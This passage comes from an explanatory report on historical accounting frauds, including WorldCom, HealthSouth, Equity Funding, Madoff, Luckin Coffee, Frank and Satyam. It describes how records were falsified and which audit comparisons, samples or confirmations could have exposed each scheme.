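If revenue drops to $9.5 billion in the next quarter while line costs stay at $5 billion, the true ratio rises to 52.6 per cent and the adjustment rises to $1.01 billion, but the reported ratio is still 42 per cent. The bad quarter shows only in the size of the adjustment, which outsiders do not see.

WorldCom also inflated its revenue by at least $958 million between early 1999 and early 2002, mainly to keep reporting double-digit growth. Handwritten notes from 1999 and 2000 show that staff subtracted actual revenue from the target and listed the entries that would fill the gap. False revenue also lowers the ratio of line costs to revenue. At a target of 42 per cent, each false dollar of revenue allows a company to report another 42 cents of line costs without exceeding the target.

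### Releasing accruals, 1999 and 2000

Removing costs from WorldCom's income statement also had to change its balance sheet. At first, the result was an understated liability. A telephone company in France might take months to bill WorldCom for a call, so WorldCom estimated the cost, recorded it as an expense immediately, and recorded a liability, called an accrual, for the same amount. If it had accrued $100 million and later learned that $92 million would be enough, it could properly release the other $8 million, which would reduce line costs by that amount in the quarter of the release.

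Because accruals are estimates, it is hard for outsiders to prove that a release is wrong. Beresford and colleagues found that Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, and his staff released accruals without analysing whether they were too large. They also saved genuine surpluses for quarters when they needed to improve reported results, and reduced line costs by releasing accruals set up for other expenses, such as taxes. The improper releases and one similar entry totalled about $3.3 billion. The releases grew from $40 million in the second quarter of 1999 to about $800 million in each of the last two quarters of 2000.

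The orders usually came after the quarter ended and began with an amount. The only recorded support for one $239 million release was a Post-it Note with the figure on it. In early 2000 the director of international fixed costs refused to release $370 million or give headquarters the account number. Headquarters got the number from a junior analyst and made the entry itself.

This method could not last. A false release reduces the recorded liability, but the French company still sends its bill, and WorldCom then has no accrual left to cover it. By the end of 2000 WorldCom had used up nearly all the accruals large enough to help.

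### Recording costs as assets, 2001 and 2002

David Myers, the controller, told colleagues that the target for 2001 was the ratio WorldCom had reported for the first quarter of 2000, 41 per cent after that quarter's improper releases. The staff who managed domestic line costs calculated that reaching it would require cuts of $2.2 billion a year, and those who had to draw up the plan thought it was fantasy. WorldCom was in effect using its own earlier false figure as the standard, as an auditor's trend test does when the base year is false.

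On 17 April 2001 the head of US operations reported that his team had found no way to reach the target, and the ratio for the quarter was likely to be about 50 per cent. Nine days later WorldCom announced 42 per cent. Most of the difference came from capitalising $544 million of line costs, which means recording them as an asset and spreading them over later years as depreciation. This treatment is right for a new cable that will carry calls for years, but wrong for last month's line rental, which has no further use.

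A junior manager had suggested the idea in July 2000, but Myers and Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, rejected it because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. WorldCom then did it for five quarters in a row, in amounts of $544 million, $560 million, $743 million, $841 million and $818 million, about $3.5 billion in total.

The figures for the second quarter of 2001 show how the method worked. The revenue below is calculated from the reported line costs and ratio.

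| Second quarter of 2001 | Without the adjustments | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $8.9bn | about $8.9bn |
| Line costs | $4.34bn | $3.73bn |
| Line costs as a share of revenue | 49% | 42% |
| Pre-tax result | −$401m | $159m |

WorldCom reduced its reported line costs by $610 million. It moved $50 million of this to overheads, which improved the ratio without adding to profit. This suggests that the ratio was a target in its own right. It recorded the remaining $560 million as assets, which turned a loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

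Sullivan later defended the entries as the cost of network capacity that would produce future revenue. Beresford and colleagues rejected this because Sullivan had no calculation of unused capacity that matched the amounts, and the only consistent result of the entries was a ratio of 42 per cent. He seems to have planned to write off the false assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002.

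### Keeping other records in line

Each entry was simple to make but left other records inconsistent with it. Property staff had to add assets that nobody had bought, and the staff who reported capital spending had to divide the extra amounts among lines of business. In August 2001 Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, sent over its plan for testing construction in progress, the account that held the false assets. Within a week the director of property accounting had moved the first quarter's $544 million to the fibre-optic cable account, as ten assets of $54.4 million each. The next month WorldCom retroactively cut its 2001 line-cost budget by $2.7 billion, because reported costs were well below the old budget.

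Revenue caused a similar problem. Head office added its entries after the quarter ended, so they were concentrated in the last month, where a monthly comparison is likely to flag them. For the third quarter of 2001, staff therefore prepared a special version of the monthly revenue report for Andersen. They moved $211 million from a head-office schedule into the figures for the sales regions and spread it over July, August and September. When they noticed a region's revenue falling, they added a few million dollars to remove the dip. The manager who gave Andersen the report later said the changes only put revenue in the right category, but nobody changed the ledger to match.

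Many employees learned about the entries because so many records had to match. By the end of 2001, some were refusing to make the entries, and their managers had to make them themselves or find someone else to do it. But Beresford and colleagues found no sign that anyone took the matter to internal audit before April 2002.

### Why Andersen's comparisons found nothing

Andersen had audited WorldCom since at least 1990, and its team spent roughly 15,000 hours on the 2001 audit. It rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but did little detailed testing of balances. It relied mostly on the company's controls and on comparisons of each line of the accounts with the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier.

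If management adjusts the accounts to match last quarter's ratio, and the auditor also expects last quarter's ratio, the reported ratio will always match the auditor's expectation, however large the fraud is. WorldCom removed $103 million of line costs in one quarter and $942 million in another, and neither amount would have moved the ratio away from what Andersen expected.

Andersen took the lack of variances to mean that it had no need to follow up. Beresford and colleagues argue that the lack of variances should have been a warning in such a volatile industry, and the odds formula from the start of the report supports them. Suppose that an honest telecoms company in a slump keeps its cost ratio within one point for a year 30 per cent of the time, and that a company which adjusts its costs to a target keeps it there 95 per cent of the time. A steady ratio then multiplies the odds of manipulation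 by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. An auditor who had put the chance of manipulation at 1 per cent should now put it at about 3 per cent, which is far from proof but is a reason to do more work on line costs. In a calm industry, where honest companies also keep a steady ratio 95 per cent of the time, a steady ratio would not change the odds.

Andersen also made mistakes with a program it partly relied on to detect unusual changes after the second and third quarters of 2001. In several cases it compared one quarter's figures for the whole company, WorldCom, Inc., with another quarter's figures for WorldCom Group, one of the two businesses into which the company had divided itself for shareholders. The investigators could not easily re-run the program, so they do not know whether it would have flagged anything if Andersen had used it correctly. It probably would not have flagged the line-cost ratio,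 which was on target in both quarters.

The ledger would have shown the entries, but managers repeatedly refused to let Andersen see the computerised version. Andersen instead asked each quarter for a list of significant top-side entries. Its work papers contain no such lists. They contain only a note of a meeting about the 1999 entries, at which Andersen found nothing unusual. An operations director who received full access to the accounting system in May 2002 found the line-cost entries in about ten minutes.

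Andersen tested capital spending by taking a small sample of authorised projects and checking an invoice or similar document for each. This can show that the company has recorded a project wrongly, but it can't reveal an asset that has no project behind it. The capitalised line costs had no authorisation, so even checking every authorised project would have missed them. To find them, Andersen would have had to start from the total in the accounts and trace it back to individual projects.

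At a meeting in June 2001 to think of ways WorldCom might commit fraud, Andersen's team named both improper capitalisation and top-side entries, but judged them unlikely and left the audit plan unchanged. Andersen's own papers showed $2.7 billion of completed projects for the first nine months of 2001, while WorldCom's property schedule showed $5.6 billion. The two figures should have matched, but Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen asked about the difference. They think the false assets may explain some of it.

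### Andersen's reply

Andersen's engagement partner told Congress in July 2002 that the firm had missed the capitalised costs partly because WorldCom never gave it the top-side entries. A good deal of evidence supports this. Sullivan and Myers both told KPMG, Andersen's successor, that WorldCom had not informed Andersen, and Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew. WorldCom's executives had also signed letters every quarter stating that they had made all financial records available.

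Andersen knew that WorldCom was refusing it access to the ledger, but it does not seem to have told the audit committee. Instead, according to a teaching case from Auburn University, it assured the committee that WorldCom's processes for line-cost accruals and for capitalising assets were effective. Andersen also had a warning that it was not seeing every top-side entry. In October 2000, WorldCom staff in Britain told Andersen's British team that US headquarters had released $33.6 million of their accruals without giving them support for it. The British team told the American team, which appears to have accepted management's explanation.

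Andersen's staff refused to speak to the investigators, who had the firm's work papers but only a small part of its employees' own files. Sullivan, Myers and Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, gave no interviews. The investigators were working for WorldCom, which had an interest in blaming its former auditor. Their judgement of what Andersen's staff were thinking therefore deserves more caution than their figures, which come mostly from the company's own records.

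### Comparisons that could have shown the fraud

Comparing WorldCom with its industry would have raised a question but probably not settled it. In July 2000 an analyst praised the company for growing by 13 to 14 per cent when the industry was growing at less than half that rate. If the industry was growing by 6 per cent, the gap was 7 or 8 points. In the study of industry benchmarks by Brazel and colleagues, that is closer to the average for honest companies than for fraudulent ones. Management also attributed the low line costs to savings from its mergers.

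Comparing capital spending with authorised projects would have been a far more powerful test, because it does not require a forecast. In the first quarter of 2001 WorldCom reported $2.235 billion of capital spending but had spent only $1.691 billion, a difference of almost a quarter of the reported total. The tolerable difference is small, because an auditor should be able to trace nearly every dollar to an authorisation. Suppliers may also have noticed the gap, since sales staff from Nortel, an equipment maker, were disappointed that they were not getting their share of WorldCom's spending.

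The auditor would still have needed an accurate list of projects. WorldCom's capital reporting group kept two versions of its monthly report, one with the false entries and one without, and managers who altered a revenue report for Andersen might have altered a project list too. Falsifying a project list would have been harder, since a network project should have engineers and suppliers the auditor can question and a site the auditor can visit.

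This comparison would not have detected the accrual releases of 1999 and 2000, which did not affect capital spending. The best evidence of those was on the balance sheet, where releases ordered by head office cut the international line-cost accruals by about 20 per cent. Andersen compared domestic line-cost accruals from one quarter to the next, but does not appear to have done the same for international ones. It could also have checked whether the accruals covered the bills that later arrived.

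Auditors could also have compared WorldCom's accounts with its tax return for 2000, where the company deducted $688 million of line costs that it had not deducted from the profit it reported to shareholders. In the accounts, it had offset those costs with released tax accruals. Companies benefit from claiming their full costs for tax, so a cost that appears only in the tax return is worth following up. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen asked about the deduction.

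Monthly figures might also have helped, since the false entries were generally booked to the last month of a quarter. In 2001 a finance manager for Europe told headquarters that she had shown Andersen only quarterly line costs, because the monthly ones had not stabilized. She later told the investigators that Andersen had received everything it asked for. If so, Andersen might have obtained the monthly figures by asking for them.

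### How internal audit found the entries

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in 2001. During an audit of capital spending, they received a chart that showed $2.3 billion under "Corporate" for the first nine months of the year, compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire network. One of them asked what the corporate projects were. The final chart showed corporate spending of $174 million, which, according to a footnote, excluded line costs and other items. The team was reviewing operations rather than the accounts, and it did not pursue the footnote.

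In May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned, internal audit head Cynthia Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit and widened it to include some of the accounting. On 29 May her team asked the director of financial planning why reports of capital spending disagreed. He said part of the difference was "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard, and referred them to Myers. Sullivan asked them to wait until the third quarter because he had things to "clean up".

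They went ahead anyway. Gene Morse, a manager on the team, got access to the journal entries and quickly found one for prepaid capacity, because the amount was very large and round. Cooper told the head of the audit committee about the problem on or about 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*. On 17 June she and a colleague questioned the accountant who had made one of the entries, who sent them to Yates or Myers. Yates claimed not to know what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries. Eight days later WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts.

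Like Andersen, Cooper's team had once lacked access. In July 2001 Myers told the employee in charge of system security to keep internal audit out of the area that showed head-office adjustments. But in 2002 the team could read the entries, and it would not accept "prepaid capacity" as an explanation until someone produced the documents behind it.

### False entries too small to examine

WorldCom's entries were easy to find because they were large. HealthSouth, an American chain of surgery and rehabilitation centres, divided its false entries into small amounts to avoid this. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2003), senior staff compared the company's actual quarterly earnings with what stock analysts expected, then met to decide which entries would make up the shortfall. Like WorldCom, HealthSouth worked backwards from a target, but its target was a profit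 figure instead of a cost ratio.

| Pre-tax earnings ($m) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | First half of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | −191 | 194 | 9 | 157 |
| Reported | 230 | 559 | 434 | 340 |
| Overstatement | 421 | 365 | 425 | 183 |

These are the SEC's allegations, and they involve about $1.4 billion. Accounting Today's *HealthSouth to Pay $100M in Deal with SEC* reported that the estimate later grew to $2.7 billion. The company paid $100 million to settle. Two former finance chiefs had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges when the SEC sued them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Sues Two Former HealthSouth Finance Chiefs*. The SEC accused the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of ordering the entries, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2005.

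The staff raised profit mostly by changing an estimate. A clinic might bill $1,000 for a treatment but expect the insurer to pay only $600. It then deducts the other $400, called the contractual adjustment, and reports revenue of $600. If it deducts only $350, revenue rises by $50 and no patient's bill changes. Auditors have few documents to check for an estimate, as with WorldCom's accruals.

Staff entered the matching false assets in the equipment records of individual facilities under the label "AP Summary". The SEC alleged that staff knew the auditors questioned additions at a facility only above a certain dollar amount, and kept each false addition below that amount. They also varied the amounts, because equal increases everywhere would have looked suspicious. HealthSouth had more than 1,800 facilities. Divided evenly among 1,800, the false profit for 2001 comes to about $236,000 per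 facility, or $59,000 a quarter.

Conference slides from HCCA, an association of health-care compliance officers, describe an early case from the second quarter of 1996. The company was about to miss expectations by a penny, equal to $7.5 million of revenue. The controller and a colleague made about 1,500 false entries, which would average about $5,000 each if they covered the whole shortfall.

Checking only the items above a size threshold is a sensible way to save time when the records are genuine, because a few large purchases often account for most of the money. But it misses false entries below the threshold, however many there are. A random sample of the small items does better, as it did against the furniture chain's many false invoices.

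The auditor would then have to look for the equipment itself, because HealthSouth also altered documents. The SEC alleged that when the auditors questioned an addition during the audit of the 2000 accounts, staff altered the invoice for a real purchase at another facility to show the facility in question. When the auditors asked for a facility's asset ledger, staff printed a new one, replacing "AP Summary" with the name of a specific piece of equipment that the facility did not have.

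The SEC did not explain how the staff learned the threshold. CFO's *Keeping Secrets* (2005) reports that the controller, Bill Owens, had spent five years at the firm that audited HealthSouth, which may be how he knew. The staff could also have worked it out from the auditors' questions over the years. Knowing the threshold would have helped the staff less if the auditors had also tested some small items that the company could not predict.

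Many small entries add up to a large total, so comparing totals can detect fraud that a size threshold misses. By September 2002, HealthSouth's accounts included about $800 million of equipment that did not exist, a tenth of its reported assets. Comparing additions to equipment with payments to suppliers would probably have revealed this, because HealthSouth had paid no suppliers for it. The same comparison would have been weaker at WorldCom, because the money had left the company. The auditor would also have had to check who received it, and would have found telephone companies where the accounts implied equipment sellers.

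## Inventing the transactions and the records behind them

WorldCom and HealthSouth changed a total first and then had to alter other records to match it. Managers can avoid much of that work by inventing customers, policies or trades first. Suppose the furniture chain's head office adds 1,500 false orders to its order database, each with a customer, a delivery date and a payment. The software then includes them in the sales, delivery and branch totals, which all agree because they come from the same records. This is a thorough form of coordinated fabrication, which means falsifying several figures or records together so that they agree.

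The false records still have to satisfy anyone who asks to see them, sometimes for many years. An insurance group, an investment adviser, a coffee chain and a student-aid company all tried to produce such records, and the amount of work they put in varied widely.

### Equity Funding's policyholders

Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, pledge them for a $400 loan, and use the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. The customer hoped the shares would earn more than the interest on the loan. From late 1967 the group owned a life insurer, which issued most of the policies.

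The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), which relies largely on the bankruptcy trustee's reports, describes two separate schemes. Equity Funding staff began recording loans that no customer had taken out, apparently as early as 1964. In 1969 they also began recording life insurance policies that nobody had bought.

| Life insurance in force | End of 1971 | End of 1972 |
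|---|---|---|
| Reported | $2.2bn | $3.2bn |
| Invented | $1.3bn | $2.1bn |
| Genuine | $0.9bn | $1.1bn |

An insurer would not normally gain by inventing policies, because each one is a promise to pay and so adds to its liabilities. Equity Funding gained by reinsuring them, which means paying other insurers to take on the risk. The reinsurers paid Equity Funding about 180 per cent of the first year's premium and were owed the premium itself, so Equity Funding received a net 80 cents or so in cash for every dollar of premium. An invented policy had no customer and brought in no premium, but Equity Funding still received the 80 cents and counted it as income.

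To keep the usual relationships between the figures intact, the insurer's staff raised commissions, medical fees and the cost of credit reports in line with the false premiums, and calculated the liability for future benefits as if the policies were real. In 1972 they used a computer to rebuild the whole year's journals, spreading the false business over the months so that no month stood out. Because some real policyholders cancel or die, they also invented cancellations and death claims, mainly to deceive the reinsurers.

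Staff produced a file for an invented policy only when the auditors picked that policy for testing. They either forged the application, medical report and policy, or used the file of a real customer whose policy had ended. This saved a great deal of work, because the number of forgeries depended on the size of the auditors' sample, not on the number of false policies. The method also relied on the auditors asking for files and then waiting for them.

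Staff prepared even less for the false loans. For the 1972 audit, they needed a list of loans that added up to the total in the ledger, of which $61 million, or 61 per cent, was false. They had the computer list the genuine loans repeatedly until the list reached that total, so each genuine dollar appeared about 2.6 times on average. The list left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number, which hid the repetition. Every line matched a genuine file, but if the auditors happened to pick the same loan twice, staff produced a forgery or the file of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits.

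Keeping the policies going was expensive. The insurer paid state premium taxes on the false policies, and from the second year it had to send the reinsurers renewal premiums that no customer had paid. It got much of the money by inventing and reinsuring more policies. If it owes renewal premiums of R and gets 80 cents for each dollar of new premium, it has to invent R ÷ 0.8 of new premiums. A share p of the old and new policies then comes up for renewal the next year, so

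next year's renewal premiums = p × (R + R ÷ 0.8) = 2.25 × p × R

In many cases the insurer guaranteed that as many as 85 per cent of the policies would continue into their second year. If 85 per cent continue every year, the renewal bill grows by 91 per cent a year. A first batch of false policies with $10 million of premiums requires $8.5 million of renewals in the second year, $16.3 million in the third and $31.1 million in the fourth. This calculation leaves out taxes and service fees and assumes no other source of cash. False cancellations would have slowed the growth, but more than 55 per cent of the policies would have had to lapse each year to stop it.

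Staff also invented the policies and the loans separately. A genuine policy sold with a loan created matching entries at the insurer and at the group's sales company, but the invented ones did not, so the balances between the companies did not agree. At the end of 1972, staff covered a $24 million gap on the insurer's books with invented bonds, supported by a forged bank confirmation. The sales company's false commission income also had no matching commission expense. Someone apparently relabelled other costs as commissions when combining the group's accounts, so the ratio looked normal only in the published figures.

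For these reasons the AICPA committee thought that ordinary audit work, properly done, had a reasonable chance of finding the fraud. For example, auditors could have printed the list of loans themselves, with full names and numbers. The committee was probably right about the loans, although it represented the auditors' own profession and did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done. Fraud in the policies was harder to find because auditors rarely wrote to policyholders, as insurers seemed to have no reason to exaggerate what they owed. The committee recommended that auditors consider writing to policyholders where reinsurance could raise profits.

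Former employees eventually exposed the company. According to Garrett (1973), then chairman of the SEC, a Wall Street Journal reporter met the agency's Los Angeles staff on 26 March 1973 and relayed former employees' accounts of false applications and policies. Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy in early April. The trustee found $143.4 million of invented or fraudulently inflated assets.

### Madoff's back-dated trades

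Bernard Madoff owned a New York brokerage that carried out real trades, but he made none for the clients whose money he managed. The SEC's *Complaint* (2009) against two of his programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, describes how the scheme worked for most accounts from the early 1990s.

Several times a year, Madoff and his deputy Frank DiPascali picked favourable past share prices, often near the lows, and recorded that the clients had bought a "basket" of shares at those prices. Some weeks later they recorded a sale, again choosing the price with hindsight. A program divided the basket among the accounts in proportion to their balances. If the basket contained a million shares of a company and a client had a thousandth of the money, the client's statement showed 1,000 shares. The computer then printed the trade confirmations and monthly statements. The statements went to 4,903 clients,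 according to American Banker's *The IT Secrets from the Liar's Lair*.

A client who checked the prices on a statement against an old newspaper would have found nothing wrong. The shares on all the statements added up to the basket. But an auditor or regulator would also have expected a broker to have records of orders, trading partners and the custody of the shares.

Madoff had learned this in 1992, when the SEC investigated Avellino & Bienes, a firm that collected money for him. DiPascali testified that Madoff had his staff rush to recreate years of account records, with new sets of false share purchases (Carrier Management, 2013). According to FBI notes quoted in Treasury & Risk's *CFO Tells How He Helped Madoff* (2012), Madoff later told DiPascali to start creating books well before any outside auditor asked for them.

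The programmers allegedly built these records in steps:

1. They selected about 20 accounts, which Madoff would present as the whole advisory business, so that reviewers would not learn about the other thousands.
2. They split each large purchase into many small trades, and gave each trade a random time, number of shares and trading partner. They also adjusted the prices for a commission of four cents a share.
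3. They worked backwards from each trade to an order, placed shortly before it.
4. They produced a false report from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central record of American shareholdings. For this they took the brokerage's real DTC file and added the invented holdings to it.

Some of the programs checked whether their own output was random enough. When Madoff, DiPascali or the programmers noticed a suspicious pattern, such as trades at equal intervals, the programmers revised the code. An outside analyst looking for such patterns would therefore have repeated a test the data had already passed.

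The records also varied with the reader. In 2005 and 2006 Madoff told American regulators that he traded through foreign dealers, and the programs listed European trading partners. A European accounting firm that reviewed him in 2005 got a version listing American ones. Both versions were meant to make the reviewer less likely to contact the listed partners. They contradicted each other, so the deception depended on reviewers not comparing them. The programs also renamed accounts to suggest that outside banks held the clients' shares. According to the Justice Department, this helped explain why the SEC would not find those shares at DTC.

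All this took few resources for a fraud of tens of billions of dollars. The programmers, O'Hara and Perez, had other duties at the brokerage, and the clients' computer needed no working software for placing or settling trades. Printing and posting took hundreds of hours of staff time. The SEC alleged that in September 2006 the programmers told Madoff they were uncomfortable with the lies, and one said he would not lie any longer. Madoff told DiPascali to offer them whatever it took to keep them quiet. They each got a raise of 24.8 per cent and a bonus of more than $60,000, and told DiPascali that asking for more might look suspicious. In 2008 they refused to make the false reports for another review, but modified the programs so that others could. A jury convicted both men in 2014.

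Madoff's main expense was paying withdrawals. A statement showing a balance of $1 million cost almost nothing to print, but he had to pay the full $1 million if the client asked for it. The invented profits helped attract clients, but also increased what he owed them. If statements showed returns of 10 per cent a year while the money, kept in bank deposits and treasury bills, earned 3 per cent, a $100 deposit would appear as $259 after ten years, with at most $134 available to pay it. Madoff covered the difference with other clients' deposits, as in any Ponzi scheme.

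The SEC had many chances to check Madoff's records against an outside source. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations, but had never verified Madoff's trading with an independent party (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

| Outside record | What the SEC did |
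|---|---|
| DTC holdings, 1992 | Got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| Trading data held by the NASD, the brokers' regulator | Drafted a request but did not send it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
| Records of a firm that Madoff said settled his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity for the period, and did not follow up |
| Madoff's options positions on one date, from the NASD | Learned that there were none, and did not follow up |
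| European trading partners | Drafted a letter but did not send it |

Madoff gave SEC investigators his DTC account number when he testified in May 2006, but they never called DTC. He had expected them to call the following Monday, and later told the inspector general that he had thought it was "the end game, over", according to passages reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) concluded that analysing trading volumes from an independent source would probably have exposed the false trades.

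Some private firms became suspicious without access to confidential records. They compared Madoff's claims with the options market and could not see how he could trade so many options, or who would take the other side of the trades. Kotz also describes complaints that his returns were far too steady and that nobody could reproduce them with the same strategy. These analytical comparisons worked because Madoff did not control the market figures.

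These doubts did not stop him. He confessed in December 2008, during the financial crisis, when clients wanted to withdraw more than he could pay.

### Luckin Coffee's sales

Unlike Madoff's advisory business, the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee had thousands of real shops with real customers. In its December 2020 complaint, the SEC alleged that from April 2019 to January 2020 Luckin invented more than $300 million of retail sales, using purchases by related parties. The false sales overstated revenue by about 28 per cent in the second quarter of 2019 and 45 per cent in the third.

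The SEC alleged that employees inflated expenses by more than $190 million to keep costs in line with the false sales. They also altered accounting and bank records and created a false operations database.

Keeping the false records consistent created a different problem for Luckin than for Equity Funding. Luckin was trying to make its losses look smaller, but each false expense, like the furniture shop's invented purchase, cancelled part of the gain from false sales. If we take the SEC's two minimum figures at face value, false expenses offset about 63 cents of each false dollar of sales, and the fraud improved the company's reported result by about $110 million.

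Outsiders tested Luckin's sales figures by counting customers. On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that was betting on a fall in Luckin's share price, published an anonymous report for which about 1,500 people had recorded more than 11,000 hours of video in the shops, covering 981 full shop-days, and collected over 25,000 receipts. The average shop sold 263 items a day, while Luckin's figures for the third quarter implied 444, or 69 per cent more.

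Chance cannot explain such a gap. If daily counts varied across shops and days with a standard deviation of 150 items, the average of 981 independent shop-days would be accurate to within about 10 items 95% of the time. A biased choice of shops could cause a larger error, and most of the count came from a later quarter than the company's figure of 444. The report's backers also stood to profit if people believed it. Even so, the shops would have had to be very unrepresentative for the count to miss two fifths of the sales.

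The report also described how Luckin's order numbers sometimes skipped ahead. This ruled out an easier way to count a day's orders, which was to buy one drink at opening time and another at closing time, then subtract the first order number from the second. The result could have included orders that did not exist.

Luckin denied the allegations, but its auditor found false transactions while auditing its 2019 accounts. On 2 April 2020 the company announced that its chief operating officer and some of his staff had apparently fabricated sales. It later agreed to pay $180 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the agency's allegations.

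### Frank's customer list

Frank, an American start-up, helped students apply for financial aid. JPMorgan bought it in 2021 for $175 million, largely to reach its customers. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, claimed it had 4.25 million customers, but it had about 300,000.

Before the purchase, the bank asked for evidence of the number. According to prosecutors, Javice asked Frank's head of engineering to generate a list of customers, and he refused. She then paid a data science professor $18,000 to do it. He used the details of real customers to generate fake ones, so that the columns of the full list would have realistic patterns.

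The list had to pass one check. Javice had objected on privacy grounds to giving the bank customers' personal details, so an outside data company examined the list instead. The company confirmed how many customers were listed and which fields contained data, but did not try to contact any of them. A row count is about the easiest test for a generated list to pass, since the person ordering the list chooses the number of rows.

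Frank could leave the false list alone until someone tried to use it, but JPMorgan had bought the company to sell things to students. Frank therefore also bought the details of real students, who had never been its customers, from a marketing company for about $105,000. The two lists together cost less than a thousandth of the purchase price.

In early 2022 JPMorgan sent test emails to about 400,000 of the supposed customers. About 28 per cent arrived, compared with the bank's usual 99 per cent, and about 1 per cent of recipients opened them. The defence argued at trial that the bank regretted the purchase for other reasons and wanted a way out. A jury convicted Javice of fraud in March 2025, and in September a judge sentenced her to 85 months in prison.

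### What a generated data set cannot supply

As with the M-score, a fabricator can run any known test that uses only the generated data, and change the program until the data pass. Madoff's programmers worked this way. A program that produces acceptable data 95 per cent of the time needs about 1.05 attempts on average, which adds almost no work. More detail does not help the reviewer much, because the same program can produce it.

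It cannot produce a policyholder who answers a letter, a share at the depository or a customer standing in a shop. If a share f of the records is false, and a reviewer picks n of them at random and follows each one to a real person or payment, the chance of meeting only genuine records is

(1 − f)ⁿ

Very few checks are enough to detect a large fraud. The table below uses the false share of Equity Funding's insurance by value and calculates the false share of Luckin's sales from the 45 per cent overstatement. It treats all records as equal in size.

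| Records | False share | Chance that five random checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding's policies, end of 1972 | 66% | 0.5% |
| Madoff's client trades | 100% | 0% |
| Luckin's sales, third quarter of 2019 | 31% | 16% |
| Frank's customers | 93% | 0.0002% |

Calling five people on Frank's list would have been a better test than counting all 4.25 million rows. Luckin's fraud is the hardest of the four to catch by checking individual records, because most of its sales were genuine. With the same share of false sales, 13 checks would bring the chance of missing the fraud below 1 per cent, but a coffee sale leaves little to follow up afterwards, so the investigators had to sit in the shops.

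The calculation assumes that the reviewer reaches the right person. When auditors wrote to Equity Funding's borrowers to confirm their loans, the company's staff addressed the letters for the false loans to colleagues and friends, who had instructions on how to reply.

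## Forging the outside evidence

The letters to Equity Funding's borrowers asked for confirmations, which are statements about a balance or contract that the auditor obtains directly from an outside party. A confirmation is normally strong evidence because the company does not produce it. If the company can intercept the request or the reply, the confirmation is no more independent than the company's own records.

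Satyam, an Indian IT services company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both reported very large bank balances that did not exist. Forged documents supported the balances in both cases, and firms from two of the largest audit networks accepted the documents for years.

### The steps of a confirmation

Suppose the furniture chain reports $20 million in a bank account. Its auditor decides to ask the bank, finds the bank's address without the chain's help, sends the request, and receives the reply at the audit firm's own office. The chain's only role is to give the bank permission to answer. If the reply differs from the ledger, or no reply arrives, the auditor contacts the bank again. But the chain can interfere at any of these steps.

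| Step | What the auditor should do | How the company can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the party | Ask whoever actually holds the money | Place an agent between the auditor and the bank |
| Finding the address | Look it up independently | Supply an address that a friend controls |
| Sending the request | Send it from the audit firm | Offer to pass it on, then keep it |
| Receiving the reply | Have it come straight to the audit firm | Collect it and hand over a forgery |
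| Resolving differences | Ask the outside party | Offer an innocent explanation |

If the chain handles the letters, a false balance will produce a matching reply about as often as a true one, so by the odds formula the auditor learns almost nothing from a match. Suppose instead that the bank replies directly to the auditor, and that true balances match 95 per cent of the time while false ones match 1 per cent, because someone has bribed a clerk. A matching reply then cuts the odds of a false balance to about a hundredth of what they were.

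False cash still appeals to fraudsters because it avoids the warning signs that a false receivable produces. Its drawback is that a real bank knows the true balance.

### Satyam's false cash

On 7 January 2009 Satyam's chairman, Ramalinga Raju, emailed a confession to India's securities regulator, SEBI. SEBI's 2018 order on the auditors, *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*, gives his figures for the end of September 2008.

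| Item | Misstatement |
|---|---|
| Bank balances that did not exist | ₹50.4bn |
| Interest that did not exist | ₹3.8bn |
| Overstated receivables | ₹4.9bn |
| Debt left out of the accounts | ₹12.3bn |
| Total | ₹71.4bn |

The false bank balances made up 94 per cent of the cash that Satyam reported. Raju said the whole gap came from several years of inflated profits, which accumulate as false assets under double entry. In the last quarter alone, Satyam reported revenue of ₹27.0 billion instead of the true ₹21.1 billion. Operating profit and the quarter's increase in cash were overstated by the same ₹5.9 billion, because Satyam had invented sales without costs and recorded the proceeds as money in the bank.

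The SEC (2011) alleged that former senior managers created more than 6,000 false invoices and that employees forged bank statements to show customers paying them. SEBI counted 7,561 false invoices. The auditors said these were among 74,625 invoices that entered the billing system through a spreadsheet import. If so, a random sample of 29 invoices from the import would have had a 95 per cent chance of including a false one.

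The auditors said their samples did include imported invoices, which they compared with work orders, timesheets and bank statements. Satyam had supplied those documents. The test of details had in effect become a consistency check, because Satyam could forge the bank statements used as evidence that customers had paid.

### Who handled the bank letters

Satyam's auditors were Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network, known together as PW India. The PCAOB (2011) found that two of them relied on Satyam's management to send the confirmation requests to the banks and to return the supposed replies. This violated the PCAOB's standard on confirmation and the firms' own audit plan.

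In its order against the firms, the SEC (2011) found that staff throughout PW India "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to clients and rarely questioned the replies. The firms' quality control did not detect the practice for many years.

Some banks wrote directly to the auditors, who had not asked them to. A New York Times report on the SEC order, reposted by TaxGuru, gives two examples.

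| Bank and date | Balance according to Satyam | Balance according to the bank |
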